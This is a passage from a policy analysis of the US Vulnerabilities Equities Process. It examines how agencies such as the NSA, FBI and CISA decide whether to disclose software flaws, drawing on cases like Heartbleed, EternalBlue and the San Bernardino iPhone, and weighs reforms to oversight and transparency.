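| Submitting agencies' recommendations, compared with the board's decisions | How many recommendations changed during review, and in which direction |
| Each agency's objections, and how many succeeded | Whether DHS changes decisions more or less often than the NSA does |
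| Unanimous decisions | How often the members disagree |
| Votes in which offensive agencies outvoted defensive ones | How often the defensive side lost openly |
| Final decisions that followed an appeal | How often an agency took a dispute to senior officials, and who won if the count included results |
| Time between finding a flaw and disclosing it | How long the government could have used flaws that it counts as disclosed |

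Wyden's office has complained that the public lacks figures on unanimous decisions, outvoted defensive agencies and appeals. Those figures would help, but comparing recommendations with decisions would be the most informative, because agencies can settle a dispute in talks before anyone votes. If the NSA proposed to keep a flaw secret and then agreed to disclose it under pressure from DHS, the records might show a unanimous decision. Counting outvoted defensive agencies would also require deciding which side the Defense Department or the Treasury was on in each case. Publishing totals for each member would avoid that problem.

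Officials have reasons to keep some of this secret. Schwartz, the former White House adviser, told The Christian Science Monitor that the government would not identify the groups in the process because it did not want adversaries to "game the system", but the White House later listed the board's members in the charter. The small number of cases is a better reason for secrecy. If ODNI reported that DHS had won two appeals in a year with 39 disclosures, a foreign intelligence service could go through that year's patches, guess which two flaws the NSA had wanted to keep, and search its old network records for signs of their use. An annual count of retained flaws could also help rivals judge whether American hacking was expanding.

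Publication might also change officials' behaviour. If they knew outsiders would count how often they lost, they might avoid formal votes or submit more trivial flaws that everyone would agree to disclose.

These arguments are strongest against publishing annual counts of retained flaws or details of individual cases, and much weaker against publishing figures such as the percentage of unanimous decisions over five years, which nobody could use to identify a product. They also don't justify keeping voting figures from the intelligence committees, which already have a legal right to the classified totals of submitted and excluded flaws. Congress could add voting figures to what the committees receive by amending the 2019 law, and it may soon revisit the process. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section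 on reviewing AI security vulnerabilities under the VEP.

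## Known cases of disclosure and secrecy

The official counts do not name products, so outsiders have to look at individual cases to see who held a flaw, who argued over it and what happened to the product's users. Only a few cases are public. Some of the evidence comes from court filings and officials speaking on the record, but most of what outsiders know about the NSA's internal debates comes from former employees who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

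### Heartbleed, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in the code since 2012, and security researchers made it public in April 2014.

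Whether any agency knew about the Heartbleed flaw before April 2014 is disputed. On 11 April 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and regularly used it to collect intelligence. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence denied this the same evening. *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed* (Wittes, 2014) reproduces their statements. The director's statement covered every part of the federal government and the whole period before April 2014, so it is hard to read narrowly.

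The denial is better supported. The Next Web's *The NSA reportedly exploited Heartbleed for 2 years, but government denies it* (2014) noted that Bloomberg offered no hard evidence, and no named witness or document seems to have confirmed the report since. The timing would also have been tight. The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, so the NSA would have had to find the flaw within about a month to have known about it for two years. An agency that studies new encryption software could have done that.

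If the denial is accurate, the board had nothing to review. If Bloomberg was right, DHS probably had no say, because the NSA, as Daniel recalls, reviewed the vulnerabilities it found internally until 2013. In either case, DHS could do nothing until the researchers published the flaw, and by then anyone could exploit it.

The episode mainly brought the equities process into public view. Daniel repeated the denial later that month in a White House post, *Heartbleed Understanding When We Disclose Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014), and listed nine questions he would ask any agency that wanted to withhold a flaw temporarily. At the time, the NSA was using a Windows flaw that would have been a difficult case under those questions.

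### EternalBlue and WannaCry, 2017

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit of a flaw in the Windows code for sharing files over a network. It gave an attacker control of a machine without a password or any action by the owner, so a program carrying it could copy itself from one unpatched computer to the next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
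| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish a first batch of NSA hacking tools |
| 8 January 2017 | The group advertises a set of Windows exploits for sale |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes the Windows exploits, EternalBlue among them |
| 12 May 2017 | Criminal software called WannaCry begins spreading with EternalBlue's help |
| 19 December 2017 | The White House publicly blames North Korea for WannaCry at a briefing |

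The NSA had still not confirmed that the flaws were its own when The Hill's *WH* covered that December briefing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that the exploits had been "stolen from the National Security Agency". The fullest account comes from former NSA employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, in a story the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. They said the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to disclose to Microsoft.

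Nobody in government has said whether the board reviewed the flaw. The dates suggest that the NSA first decided to keep it when, by Daniel's account, other agencies were not seeing what the NSA found. The board could have reviewed the flaw after the White House revived the process in spring 2014, and it might have voted to retain it. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) inferred that the NSA brought the flaw to the process only when it could no longer prevent a leak. This is a commentator's guess, which the Post's sources neither confirm nor contradict. One of those sources, a former senior administration official, recalled a decision after the August 2016 leak that the NSA should alert any affected vendors, because the leaked exploits had lost much of their intelligence value. The Post did not report who made that decision.

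The answers to several of Daniel's nine questions favoured disclosure. He asked how widely people used the product, and hospitals, ministries and banks all over the world ran Windows. He asked how much harm an adversary could do, and one former employee told the Post that if a target turned the exploit against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". He also asked whether the government could use a flaw briefly and then disclose it, but the NSA used this one for years. The argument for keeping the flaw secret was the intelligence it produced, which one former employee called "unreal". The popularity of Windows also favoured secrecy. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, explained that flaws in widely used software can be especially valuable to an intelligence agency because they may open up more targets.

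In the early years, NSA operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target before using the exploit. The board can impose similar limits on a retained flaw, but the NSA's requirement is poor evidence of defensive influence. According to the former employees, the agency imposed it because the exploit often crashed the target's computer, which could have alerted the target.

DHS could not protect anyone from the flaw unless the NSA told it about the flaw. It is also unclear how quickly the NSA warned Microsoft after the theft. Schneier on Security's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (2017) used timestamps in the leaked files to date the theft to 2012 or 2013. It counted eight Windows flaws in the April release. Microsoft had already fixed four of them, including one that attackers had been using before the 2014 patch. Microsoft fixed the other four only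 after the NSA reported them in early 2017. If those dates are right, whoever took the files could have had working exploits for more than three years before Microsoft knew about the flaws.

The NSA may not have known for most of that time that anyone had stolen the exploits. It had a clear warning on 8 January 2017, when the Shadow Brokers listed them for sale. *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (emptywheel, 2017) notes that this gave the agency 96 days to alert Microsoft before the group published the files. The NSA did so early enough for Microsoft to have a patch ready a month before publication.

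Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry arrived, but many computer owners had not installed it. The program encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017), and disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that it had "cost billions", as Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reported.

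DHS's best chance to reduce the damage probably came between the patch and the attack. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA had done its job by informing Microsoft, but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. Microsoft publishes dozens of patches in a typical month, and companies deciding which to install first had no official warning that criminals would soon have a ready-made exploit for this one. If DHS knew the flaw had come from the NSA's stolen files, it could have given that warning, perhaps without explaining how it knew. No published account establishes whether DHS knew this.

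Once the attack began, DHS responded quickly. Jeanette Manfra, then its assistant secretary for cybersecurity, described the day at the December briefing (White House, 2017). Her staff first heard of a problem from partners in the Asia-Pacific region. By mid-afternoon they had the major internet providers sharing information, and by nine that evening more than 30 companies were on their calls. They worked with the health department to contact hospitals and published technical advice on stopping the program. American organisations suffered much less than British ones. Bossert attributed this to preparation but also admitted that "we got lucky", because a programmer had found a way to switch WannaCry off.

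Bossert also said that the NSA was "not at all" at fault, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. Asked about the equities process, he replied that the government generally tells companies about the flaws it finds, in an exchange quoted in emptywheel's *The Bankrupt Attribution of WannaCry*. emptywheel objected that he was treating a flaw and an exploit as the same thing. The difference mattered because turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes time and skill, and the Shadow Brokers had published a finished exploit.

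Bossert was proud of how transparent the process had become, but the White House had published the new charter only a month before he spoke. Publishing it in November 2017 does not show how the NSA or the board had handled EternalBlue. Henderson (2017), in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, reports that Joyce promised at the charter's release that annual reports would rebut claims of "massive" stockpiles. The public has since received one page of figures, covering a single year.

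### The San Bernardino iPhone, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted to unlock the iPhone 5c that one of them, Syed Farook, had used, and the Justice Department went to court to force Apple to help. The department dropped the case in March 2016, after an outside company provided a method that let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data.

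In a statement carried by GBH (2016), Amy Hess, the FBI's head of science and technology, said the bureau had bought the use of the method but not the rights to technical details of how it worked. She argued that the board could not do its job without "sufficient detail about the nature and extent of a vulnerability". Two weeks earlier, unnamed Obama administration sources had told reporters that the seller had sole legal ownership of the method, and that the process was not set up to handle flaws that private companies discover and own, according to Fortune (2016).

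Hess's explanation may be accurate, but the FBI had agreed to purchase terms that left it without the technical details. Its director, James Comey, suggested in remarks reported by PBS that the bureau paid more than $1 million, and it could have asked for the details as part of that price. The seller might have refused or charged far more, since the method would be worth little to other customers if Apple could fix the flaw. By accepting the terms, the FBI decided the question of disclosure before any defensive agency could take part. By the FBI's account, nobody in the government could describe the flaw, so DHS could not measure the danger to other iPhone owners.

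The FBI did not tell Apple how the method worked. A 2021 Washington Post investigation, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified the seller as Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, and reported that one of the flaws was in open-source code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla found and fixed the flaw a month or two after the FBI opened the phone, apparently without knowing that anyone had used it. If that account is right, a method that sold for about a million dollars relied partly on a flaw that stayed secret only briefly after the FBI used it.

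The FBI did disclose a different Apple flaw through the equities process. Apple told Reuters that the bureau had reported the flaw, which affected older iPhones and Macs, on 14 April 2016, and that it was the first the bureau had ever passed on in this way. Apple had already fixed it in software released the previous autumn. The report would presumably count as a disclosure in the official figures, although it came too late to help anyone who kept their devices up to date.

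### The Tor Browser exploit, 2015 to 2017

The FBI's use of a flaw in Tor Browser is better documented in court records than any other case in this section. Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox that hides users' locations by passing their traffic through several computers. In February 2015 the FBI seized the server of Playpen, a site where people shared images of child sexual abuse and which they reached through Tor, and kept the site running for about two weeks. A federal magistrate in Virginia issued a warrant allowing the bureau to use an exploit that made visitors' computers send their real internet addresses to investigators.

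One defendant, a Washington State school employee named Jay Michaud, asked for the complete code so that an expert could check what the FBI had done to his computer. In May 2016, Judge Robert Bryan eventually accepted that the government had a legitimate reason to keep the exploit secret. But he also decided that Michaud could not get a fair trial without seeing it, and he excluded the evidence the FBI had gathered with it. In March 2017, prosecutors asked to drop the case, saying they could not reveal the exploit at that time. They left open the possibility of charging Michaud again. Other judges did not require prosecutors to disclose the code, and many Playpen prosecutions ended in convictions.

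The public filings do not establish whether the board ever reviewed the flaw. In May 2016, Mozilla asked the court to make the government disclose any flaw in Firefox to the company before telling the defence, so that it could protect its users first. Mozilla said the government had refused to confirm whether the flaw was in Firefox's code. Judge Bryan denied the request and advised the company to take its concerns to the government. This in effect left the decision on disclosure to the equities process, in which Mozilla had no part.

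A defensive agency on the board could reasonably have argued for telling Mozilla about the vulnerability once the operation ended. Hundreds of millions of people used Firefox, and dissidents and journalists relied on Tor, which the State Department had helped to fund. But DHS might not have done so, because its own investigators pursue people who share images of child abuse.

### The Windows certificate flaw, 2020

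Windows uses digital certificates to judge whether a program or website is genuine. By late 2019, the NSA had found a mistake in how Windows 10 and some server versions checked certificates based on elliptic-curve cryptography, a common form of encryption. An attacker could forge a certificate that Windows would accept and use it to pass off a malicious program as one from a trusted company or to read traffic that users thought was private.

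The NSA reported the flaw to Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January 2020. The NSA published its own advisory the same day and, for the first time, let Microsoft publicly credit it for reporting a flaw. CISA issued Emergency Directive 20-02 that day, which required civilian federal agencies to patch every affected computer by 29 January. CISA said it knew of no attacks using the flaw, but that attackers could study the patch to work out how to exploit unpatched computers. Independent researchers published working demonstrations of such exploits within about two days.

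McNerney had found this missing in 2017. The public knew that the NSA considered the flaw serious, and federal agencies had an order with a deadline. DHS had had the legal power to issue emergency directives since 2015 but first used it in 2019. It could have ordered federal agencies to install the EternalBlue patch in March 2017, although the order would not have bound British hospitals.

The case is only weak evidence that CISA can bring about a disclosure, though it is much stronger evidence that CISA can act on one. Neither the NSA's advisory nor the directive described a review by the board, and the NSA had several reasons of its own to disclose. The military used Windows 10 heavily, and a forged certificate could have fooled its computers too. The agency had also set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate a few months earlier and wanted companies to trust it. CISA may have argued for disclosure,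 but the NSA could have disclosed the flaw anyway.

The cooperation continued in April 2021, when Microsoft credited the NSA with reporting serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and CISA gave federal agencies less than three days to install the fixes.

### The Kaseya key, 2021, a comparison

The FBI faced a similar choice in July 2021 over a decryption key rather than a software flaw. A Russian-speaking criminal group called REvil had attacked Kaseya, a Florida company whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. The attack encrypted the files of up to 1,500 businesses, and the Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed about 800 shops because its tills stopped working. According to the Washington Post, which relied largely on current and former officials, the FBI soon obtained the key to unlock the files by getting into REvil's servers, but kept it for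 almost three weeks.

A decryption key is outside the equities process because there is nothing for a software maker to patch, but the FBI still had to weigh helping victims against protecting an operation. It was planning to act against REvil and feared that handing over the key would alert the group. REvil went offline in mid-July before the operation could start, and the FBI gave Kaseya the key on 21 July. By then some victims had already rebuilt their systems or paid for help.

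Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told a Senate committee that the government made such decisions "as a group, not unilaterally", and that investigators also needed time to test the key. The Post likewise reported that other agencies had agreed to the delay. It is unclear from these accounts whether CISA was among them, or whether it agreed willingly. If it took part, the case would be a reason not to assume that a defensive agency always argues for helping victims at once. Its officials may have expected that breaking up REvil would spare more companies than releasing the key early.

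### Cases since 2024

No leak or lawsuit since 2024 appears to have exposed another retained flaw on the scale of EternalBlue. But in April 2024 Microsoft revealed that hackers from Russian military intelligence had exploited a flaw that the NSA had reported to the company. Microsoft had patched the flaw, which was in the Windows component that manages printing, in October 2022. The hackers had been using it since at least June 2020, and perhaps since April 2019, against governments and other organisations in Ukraine, Western Europe and North America. CISA added it to its list of flaws that federal agencies must fix by a set date.

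Neither Microsoft nor the NSA has explained how the agency found the flaw. The NSA might have discovered it independently, without knowing Russia was using it, or it might have caught Russian hackers using it. Foreign Policy's *Is the NSA Doing More Harm Than Good in Not Disclosing Exploits?* (2017) described the second situation as one of the hardest the process faces. When the NSA learns of a flaw by breaking into an adversary's systems, it knows that someone else has the flaw, so the defensive argument for disclosure is strong. But the adversary could infer from a sudden patch that the NSA was watching. A delay of weeks or months in such a case could reflect a dispute between offensive and defensive agencies that outsiders would not see.

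The PHP flaws of 2026 are a useful comparison, although no public evidence shows that any agency knew about them before OpenAI's report. The FBI, the NSA and CISA jointly warned about them on 21 October, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The following month, the NSA's internal network, which carries classified information, went offline. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after staff installed the PHP patches. If the NSA had discovered the flaws first and kept them for spying, it would have left a weakness in a network it depended on.

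### Were defensive agencies overruled or left out?

Critics of the process tend to assume either that DHS and its allies argued for disclosure in these cases and lost, or that the agencies that held the flaws never consulted them. More votes, better evidence or a stronger right of appeal would help an agency that keeps losing, but not one that never hears about the flaw.

No official, court filing or unnamed source has described DHS opposing keeping one of these flaws secret and being outvoted. The only recorded internal argument about EternalBlue was among NSA officials.

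The evidence that defensive agencies were left out is better, though it rests on two cases. Hess said on the record that the FBI would not submit the iPhone method, so the board never had a chance to vote on it. The evidence for EternalBlue is circumstantial. It combines Daniel's recollection of how the process worked before 2014 with the former employees' estimate of when the NSA began using the exploit, and it covers only the first years of use. After 2014, DHS might have learned about the flaw and either objected or agreed that the intelligence was worth the risk.

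Both accounts overlook a third possibility, that the defensive agencies agreed willingly. In the Kaseya case, officials said that several agencies had accepted the delay together. With the Windows certificate flaw, the NSA and CISA seem to have wanted the same thing. For the Tor Browser exploit, the printing flaw and EternalBlue after 2014, the record does not show whether DHS was absent, outvoted or persuaded.

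These cases are also a poor sample, because none of them became public through what happened on the board. A thief exposed EternalBlue, a defendant's lawyers forced the Tor exploit into court, and the iPhone case became famous because the Justice Department had sued Apple. The NSA chose to publicise the certificate flaw at a time when it wanted credit for helping defenders. The disputes that would reveal most about CISA's influence are the least likely to become known. If DHS persuaded the NSA to disclose a flaw last year, the result was probably an ordinary line in a vendor's list of patches, and if DHS lost the argument, the flaw is probably still secret.

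The known cases are also old. If the Shadow Brokers' files date from 2012 or 2013, they predate the White House's revival of the process, so they are better evidence about the NSA's internal review than about the board. The FBI bought the iPhone method before the 2017 charter, but the case may still be a good guide to current practice because the charter allows agreements with sellers to keep a flaw out of review.

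### The intelligence the public cannot see

Defenders of the NSA reply that any such list is biased against secrecy, because the harm from a leaked exploit is public while the benefits of using it are classified. The former employee who called EternalBlue's results "unreal" did not reveal what the NSA had learned or whom it had protected. Daniel's post gave examples of what the government might do with a retained flaw, such as stop a terrorist attack or discover more dangerous flaws that adversaries were already using. If EternalBlue had benefits like these, a fair assessment would have to weigh them against the cancelled operations in British hospitals.

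The Playpen operation is the exception, because criminal cases produce public results. The FBI reported in 2017 that the investigation had led to at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, and that police had identified or rescued 55 American children and 296 in other countries. These figures cover the whole investigation, but it would have been far smaller without the exploit, since investigators had few other ways to find people who were using Tor. Anyone who thinks agencies should always disclose flaws immediately has to explain why the FBI should have told Mozilla about this one before using it.

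The reply is a persuasive reason for using some flaws for a while, but a former employee's enthusiasm is weak evidence of value, since people who spent years running an operation are likely to think well of it. Even if the intelligence was valuable, the NSA may have been able to get it without this particular flaw. Daniel's questions included whether the government could get the same information another way, and no public account of EternalBlue includes an answer.

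The argument is weakest for the period after the August 2016 leak. By the former official's account, the leaked tools had already lost much of their value, and the NSA was going to alert the affected vendors. The Windows exploits were not in that first batch, so the NSA may have hoped they were still safe. But its officials knew someone had stolen hacking tools from the agency, and Microsoft seems to have learned of the Windows flaws only months later. Each month of delay gave the NSA a little more use of exploits it might already have lost, and left Microsoft and its customers less time to prepare.

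## What participants report and what CISA brings to the board

The known cases show little about how agencies argue over whether to disclose a flaw. Several people who ran or observed the process have talked about it publicly, but nearly all of them worked at the White House or the NSA. No current or former DHS or CISA official appears to have publicly described a case in which board members disagreed. Jeanette Manfra's account of her department's response to WannaCry starts on the day of the attack, when it was too late to argue about disclosure.

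### The years when the process barely ran, 2010 to 2013

Michael Daniel, who has given the fullest account of the early years, became President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator in 2012. He knew about the first two years of the process mainly from others and was partly responsible for what followed. He told Zero Day that while the NSA was reviewing the vulnerabilities it found, there was no "robust process at the NSC level" to bring in the other agencies.

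He had been gentler in 2014, while still in office. He told Wired, in an interview that Schwartz and Knake quote, that the agencies had probably been disclosing flaws by default without telling each other as regularly as the policy required. Specialists at different agencies might still have been in touch. By this account, a DHS engineer could have heard about a flaw from a colleague at the NSA, but DHS would not have had a vote on it.

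Jason Healey's article *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* quotes an unnamed former NSC staff member who was blunter than Daniel. This person said the process was "dormant" and the NSA "did not formally include outside agencies". Daniel's account is credible partly because it reflects badly on his own office.

Even a functioning board would have missed many of the flaws the NSA already held. The 2010 policy exempted flaws that agencies had discovered before it took effect, and Healey found that the policy did not require members to reconsider flaws they had decided to keep. Before 2010, the NSA's director had made these decisions alone. Michael Hayden, who held that job from 1999 to 2005, told Healey's team that officials never took these decisions lightly, but that they might once have "trended toward offense".

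### What changed in 2014

After Edward Snowden leaked thousands of NSA documents in 2013, Obama asked five outside experts to review the agency's work. That December, their report recommended that NSC staff manage a regular interagency review of zero-days. According to Schwartz and Knake, the report did not mention that such a process already existed. The experts may not have known about it, or they may have left it out because it was still classified.

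Obama accepted the recommendation in January 2014. Daniel became the board's chair and still held that role in June 2016, when FCW published *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures*. The NSA remained the secretariat but could no longer decide by itself what to do with the flaws it found. At his confirmation hearing to lead the NSA, Admiral Michael Rogers told senators that whenever the agency kept a flaw secret under the new process, it would also consult DHS and others on reducing the risk.

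Healey and a class of graduate students estimated that the NSA probably kept dozens of flaws a year before 2014, and that the government kept fewer than ten a year afterwards. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of outside influence. But Obama made disclosure the default and appointed his own adviser to chair the process in the same month, and the NSA was under heavy criticism over Snowden's leaks. Any of these could have reduced the number without DHS persuading anyone.

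The earlier estimate also implies that the NSA was finding about 270 flaws a year, if it kept 24 of them and released 91 percent, as it claimed. The same release rate would put the fiscal 2023 total at about 43. The NSA may have found far more flaws in the earlier period, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

A former NSA operator told the Washington Post that the agency had "hundreds" of such flaws and had disclosed none of them, as Healey recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA hack reveals flaws in White House zero-day process*. An operator works with the flaws the agency has kept and might never hear about those its defensive staff reported to vendors. The remark therefore casts serious doubt on Healey's estimate of the stockpile, but little on the NSA's disclosure rate.

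People interviewed by Healey's team said that the revived board met regularly and that assistant secretaries and their deputies took part. Schwartz and Knake also thought it was working well by 2016. Both had worked for the NSC, which reviewed their paper before publication, so they were not detached observers. They still found the earlier lapse "troubling" and warned that the process could lapse again once officials lost interest.

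### When the NSA wanted to disclose

Rob Joyce led the NSA's main hacking unit before he became the White House coordinator in 2017. According to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*, he said at the charter's release that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" to make its own systems safer. Joyce knew how valuable such capabilities were to an intelligence agency, but he was also defending a policy he had just announced. He did not say who had argued for giving them up. It could have been DHS, the NSA's own defensive staff, or hackers like those Healey and Daniel recall, who thought a flaw was too dangerous to leave open.

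Other NSA leaders have also stressed how much the agency discloses. In November 2014, Rogers said that "by orders of magnitude, the greatest number of vulnerabilities we find, we share". He was probably speaking loosely, because "orders of magnitude" literally means at least a hundred disclosures for every flaw kept, and the NSA's 91 percent works out at about ten to one.

Joyce said the board reviewed each retained flaw every six months, but the charter published that day required a review only once a year. If the board kept to the six-month schedule, a DHS official who lost the first vote would have had twice as many chances to reopen the case.

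These accounts suggest that the NSA and CISA don't simply oppose each other on the board. The NSA's defensive staff may argue for disclosure before the agency submits a flaw, so a CISA official could find allies within the NSA. The two agencies already work together on ordinary disclosure. In July 2026, they and three foreign partners published advice on how software makers should handle researchers' reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

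An ally inside the NSA would not necessarily give CISA more influence. If the NSA's defensive staff had already persuaded the agency's leaders, CISA's support would be welcome but unnecessary. If the staff had failed, CISA would be repeating a case those leaders had already rejected, and would need new evidence or support from other departments.

### Who chairs the board now

The 2017 charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the board. Joyce left the job in May 2018, and John Bolton, then the national security adviser, abolished the position the same month. The White House does not appear to have said publicly who chairs the board in late 2026.

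The closest match is the NSC's senior director for cyber, a post Alexei Bulazel held in 2025. The charter refers to an official on the NSC staff, and the senior director does much of the coordinator's old work. But the job title is weak evidence of who chairs the board, since the president can assign that role to someone else.

Another possible chair is the national cyber director. Congress created that office in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced Sean Cairncross in November 2026, and it was unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job. If she kept it and chaired the board, the Defense Department would provide the chair, the secretariat and the NSA's delegation. That would seem to disadvantage DHS, but Davies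 might be more sympathetic to CISA than an intelligence official would be, because a chief information officer is responsible for protecting military networks.

The chair matters because the early failure, according to Daniel, came partly from the lack of a working process at the NSC. In November 2026 the White House was dealing with outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributed them to patches for flaws that AI had found. A chair preoccupied with such outages could neglect the board's meetings, and outsiders might not notice for years, as happened after 2010.

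If DHS appealed a decision, it would also have to persuade officials above the chair. Marco Rubio, who oversees the NSC staff as national security adviser, is also secretary of state, and the State Department has its own seat on the board.

### Fewer staff and acting leaders

*CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025 and has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. The loss was nearly 1,000 employees, according to figures cited at a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026. These figures imply that the workforce fell from about 3,000 to a little over 2,000.

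The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. In a question at the hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin treated the $385 million as a cut already made, according to Gooding (2026) in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*. Some of the 867 positions may already be vacant, so adding them to the earlier losses could count some jobs twice.

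The NSA's workforce and budget are classified, so an exact comparison isn't possible. According to a budget document that Snowden leaked, the agency requested $10.8 billion for fiscal 2013, including about $25 million to secretly buy software flaws. The FBI's published figures show more than 35,000 employees and a budget of over $10 billion a year in recent years. CISA's budget was somewhat less than $3 billion before the cuts. The NSA has had upheavals too, including President Trump's dismissal of its director in April 2025, but it is still much larger than CISA.

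Reviewing a flaw takes only a few specialists, so an agency's total size is a poor measure of what it can do on the board. If the board considered 60 flaws a year, CISA would receive slightly more than one a week. Five experienced analysts with security clearances might be able to keep up, even at a much smaller CISA. The government has not published how many people CISA assigns to this work or whether any have left.

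The lack of permanent leaders may hurt more. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February, and the head of CISA's cybersecurity division was also an acting official in July. An acting official can object to the NSA's plans like anyone else. But if the board votes to keep a flaw, someone senior at DHS has to decide whether an appeal is worth pursuing, and an acting leader may have more trouble persuading the secretary to pursue it.

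Trump's nominee for CISA director, Palantir chief information security officer Michael LoSapio, did not promise senators that he would seek more staff, saying he would first work out where the gaps were. He also declined to call the January 2021 Capitol riot an attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal said LoSapio had disqualified himself by showing a lack of independence from the White House, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*.

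Blumenthal's criticism is relevant to the equities process, although nobody at the hearing seems to have mentioned the process. The White House runs the board and settles its appeals, so a director who avoided disagreeing with the White House would be little help to DHS in a difficult case. LoSapio may never take the job, since Democrats take control of the Senate in January. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported that Senators Ron Wyden and Thom Tillis planned to place holds on his nomination, which would delay a vote.

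### What CISA can find out for itself

CISA's vulnerability response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the branch, said the number was clearly higher than a year earlier. CISA also oversees the CVE Program, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard identifier. Analysts who see this many reports should be good at judging whether a flaw is an ordinary mistake that somebody else will soon find, which would help them test the NSA's claim that nobody else could exploit it.

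Work for the board also takes time from CISA's regular caseload, since an analyst who spends five days on a secret flaw can't spend them on reports from researchers. Cerkovnik said CISA was considering automating some of the sorting of reports to save its limited staff time. That could free people for the board, but they would still need clearances and a secure place to work.

CISA relies on outside organisations for some of its ordinary disclosure work. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the CVE Program. CISA's main tool for coordinating disclosures is a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. These arrangements work well for reports that CISA intends to publish, but they are less useful for a flaw that the NSA wants to keep, because CISA could consult only people with the right clearances and the NSA's permission.

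The FBI has skilled technical staff too, but they could not assess the San Bernardino method without its technical details, and neither could CISA's.

CISA's best contribution is probably its knowledge of who uses a product. It collects information about the hardware and software on civilian federal networks, scans the internet for exposed equipment, and works with utilities and hospitals. Since 2021 it has also been able to subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable devices. But subpoenas are a poor fit for a secret review because the law requires CISA to notify the owners it identifies.

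The proposed cuts would affect this knowledge. MeriTalk lists critical infrastructure protection and "stakeholder engagement", which includes contact with companies and states, among the areas that would lose money. Slotkin said that in July CISA had identified a threat to water systems and then briefed the states. Staff who do that work know which water companies use a particular controller and how quickly they could replace it. The NSA could estimate the number of controllers from an internet scan, but would find it harder to learn that a small utility has one engineer and no spare parts.

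The administration argues that restructuring would return CISA to its core work of defending federal networks and infrastructure. If so, CISA might lose election staff without becoming weaker on the board. But the proposal also cuts infrastructure protection, and CISA most needs expertise in that area when the NSA proposes to keep a flaw in industrial equipment secret.

CISA also has to convince other agencies that it can keep a secret. In May 2026 a reporter told the agency that keys to some of its cloud systems were in a public code repository. Guillaume Valadon, the researcher who found them, had sent nine emails without an answer, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA admitted that it had no plan for this kind of incident and had to write one while dealing with it.

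An NSA official could cite the episode as a reason to give CISA as few details as possible. The argument would be awkward coming from the NSA, which lost EternalBlue. CISA also published a frank account of what went wrong, and Valadon praised it for doing so.

### Proposals to change who runs the process

Reformers have repeatedly tried to move control of the process away from the NSA.

| Proposal | Defect it addressed | Who would run the process | What happened |
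|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's review group, 2013 | The NSA decided largely by itself | NSC staff | Obama accepted it, with broader exceptions |
| Schwartz and Knake, 2016 | The process could lapse, and the NSA kept the records | DHS as secretariat, with a presidential order naming the decision-maker | The 2017 charter adopted some of it but left the secretariat at the NSA |
| PATCH Act, 2017 | No law governed the process | The secretary of homeland security as chair | Neither chamber passed it |
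| Cyber Vulnerability Disclosure Reporting Act, 2017 | Congress knew little about how DHS disclosed flaws | No change | The House passed it in January 2018, but the Senate did not |
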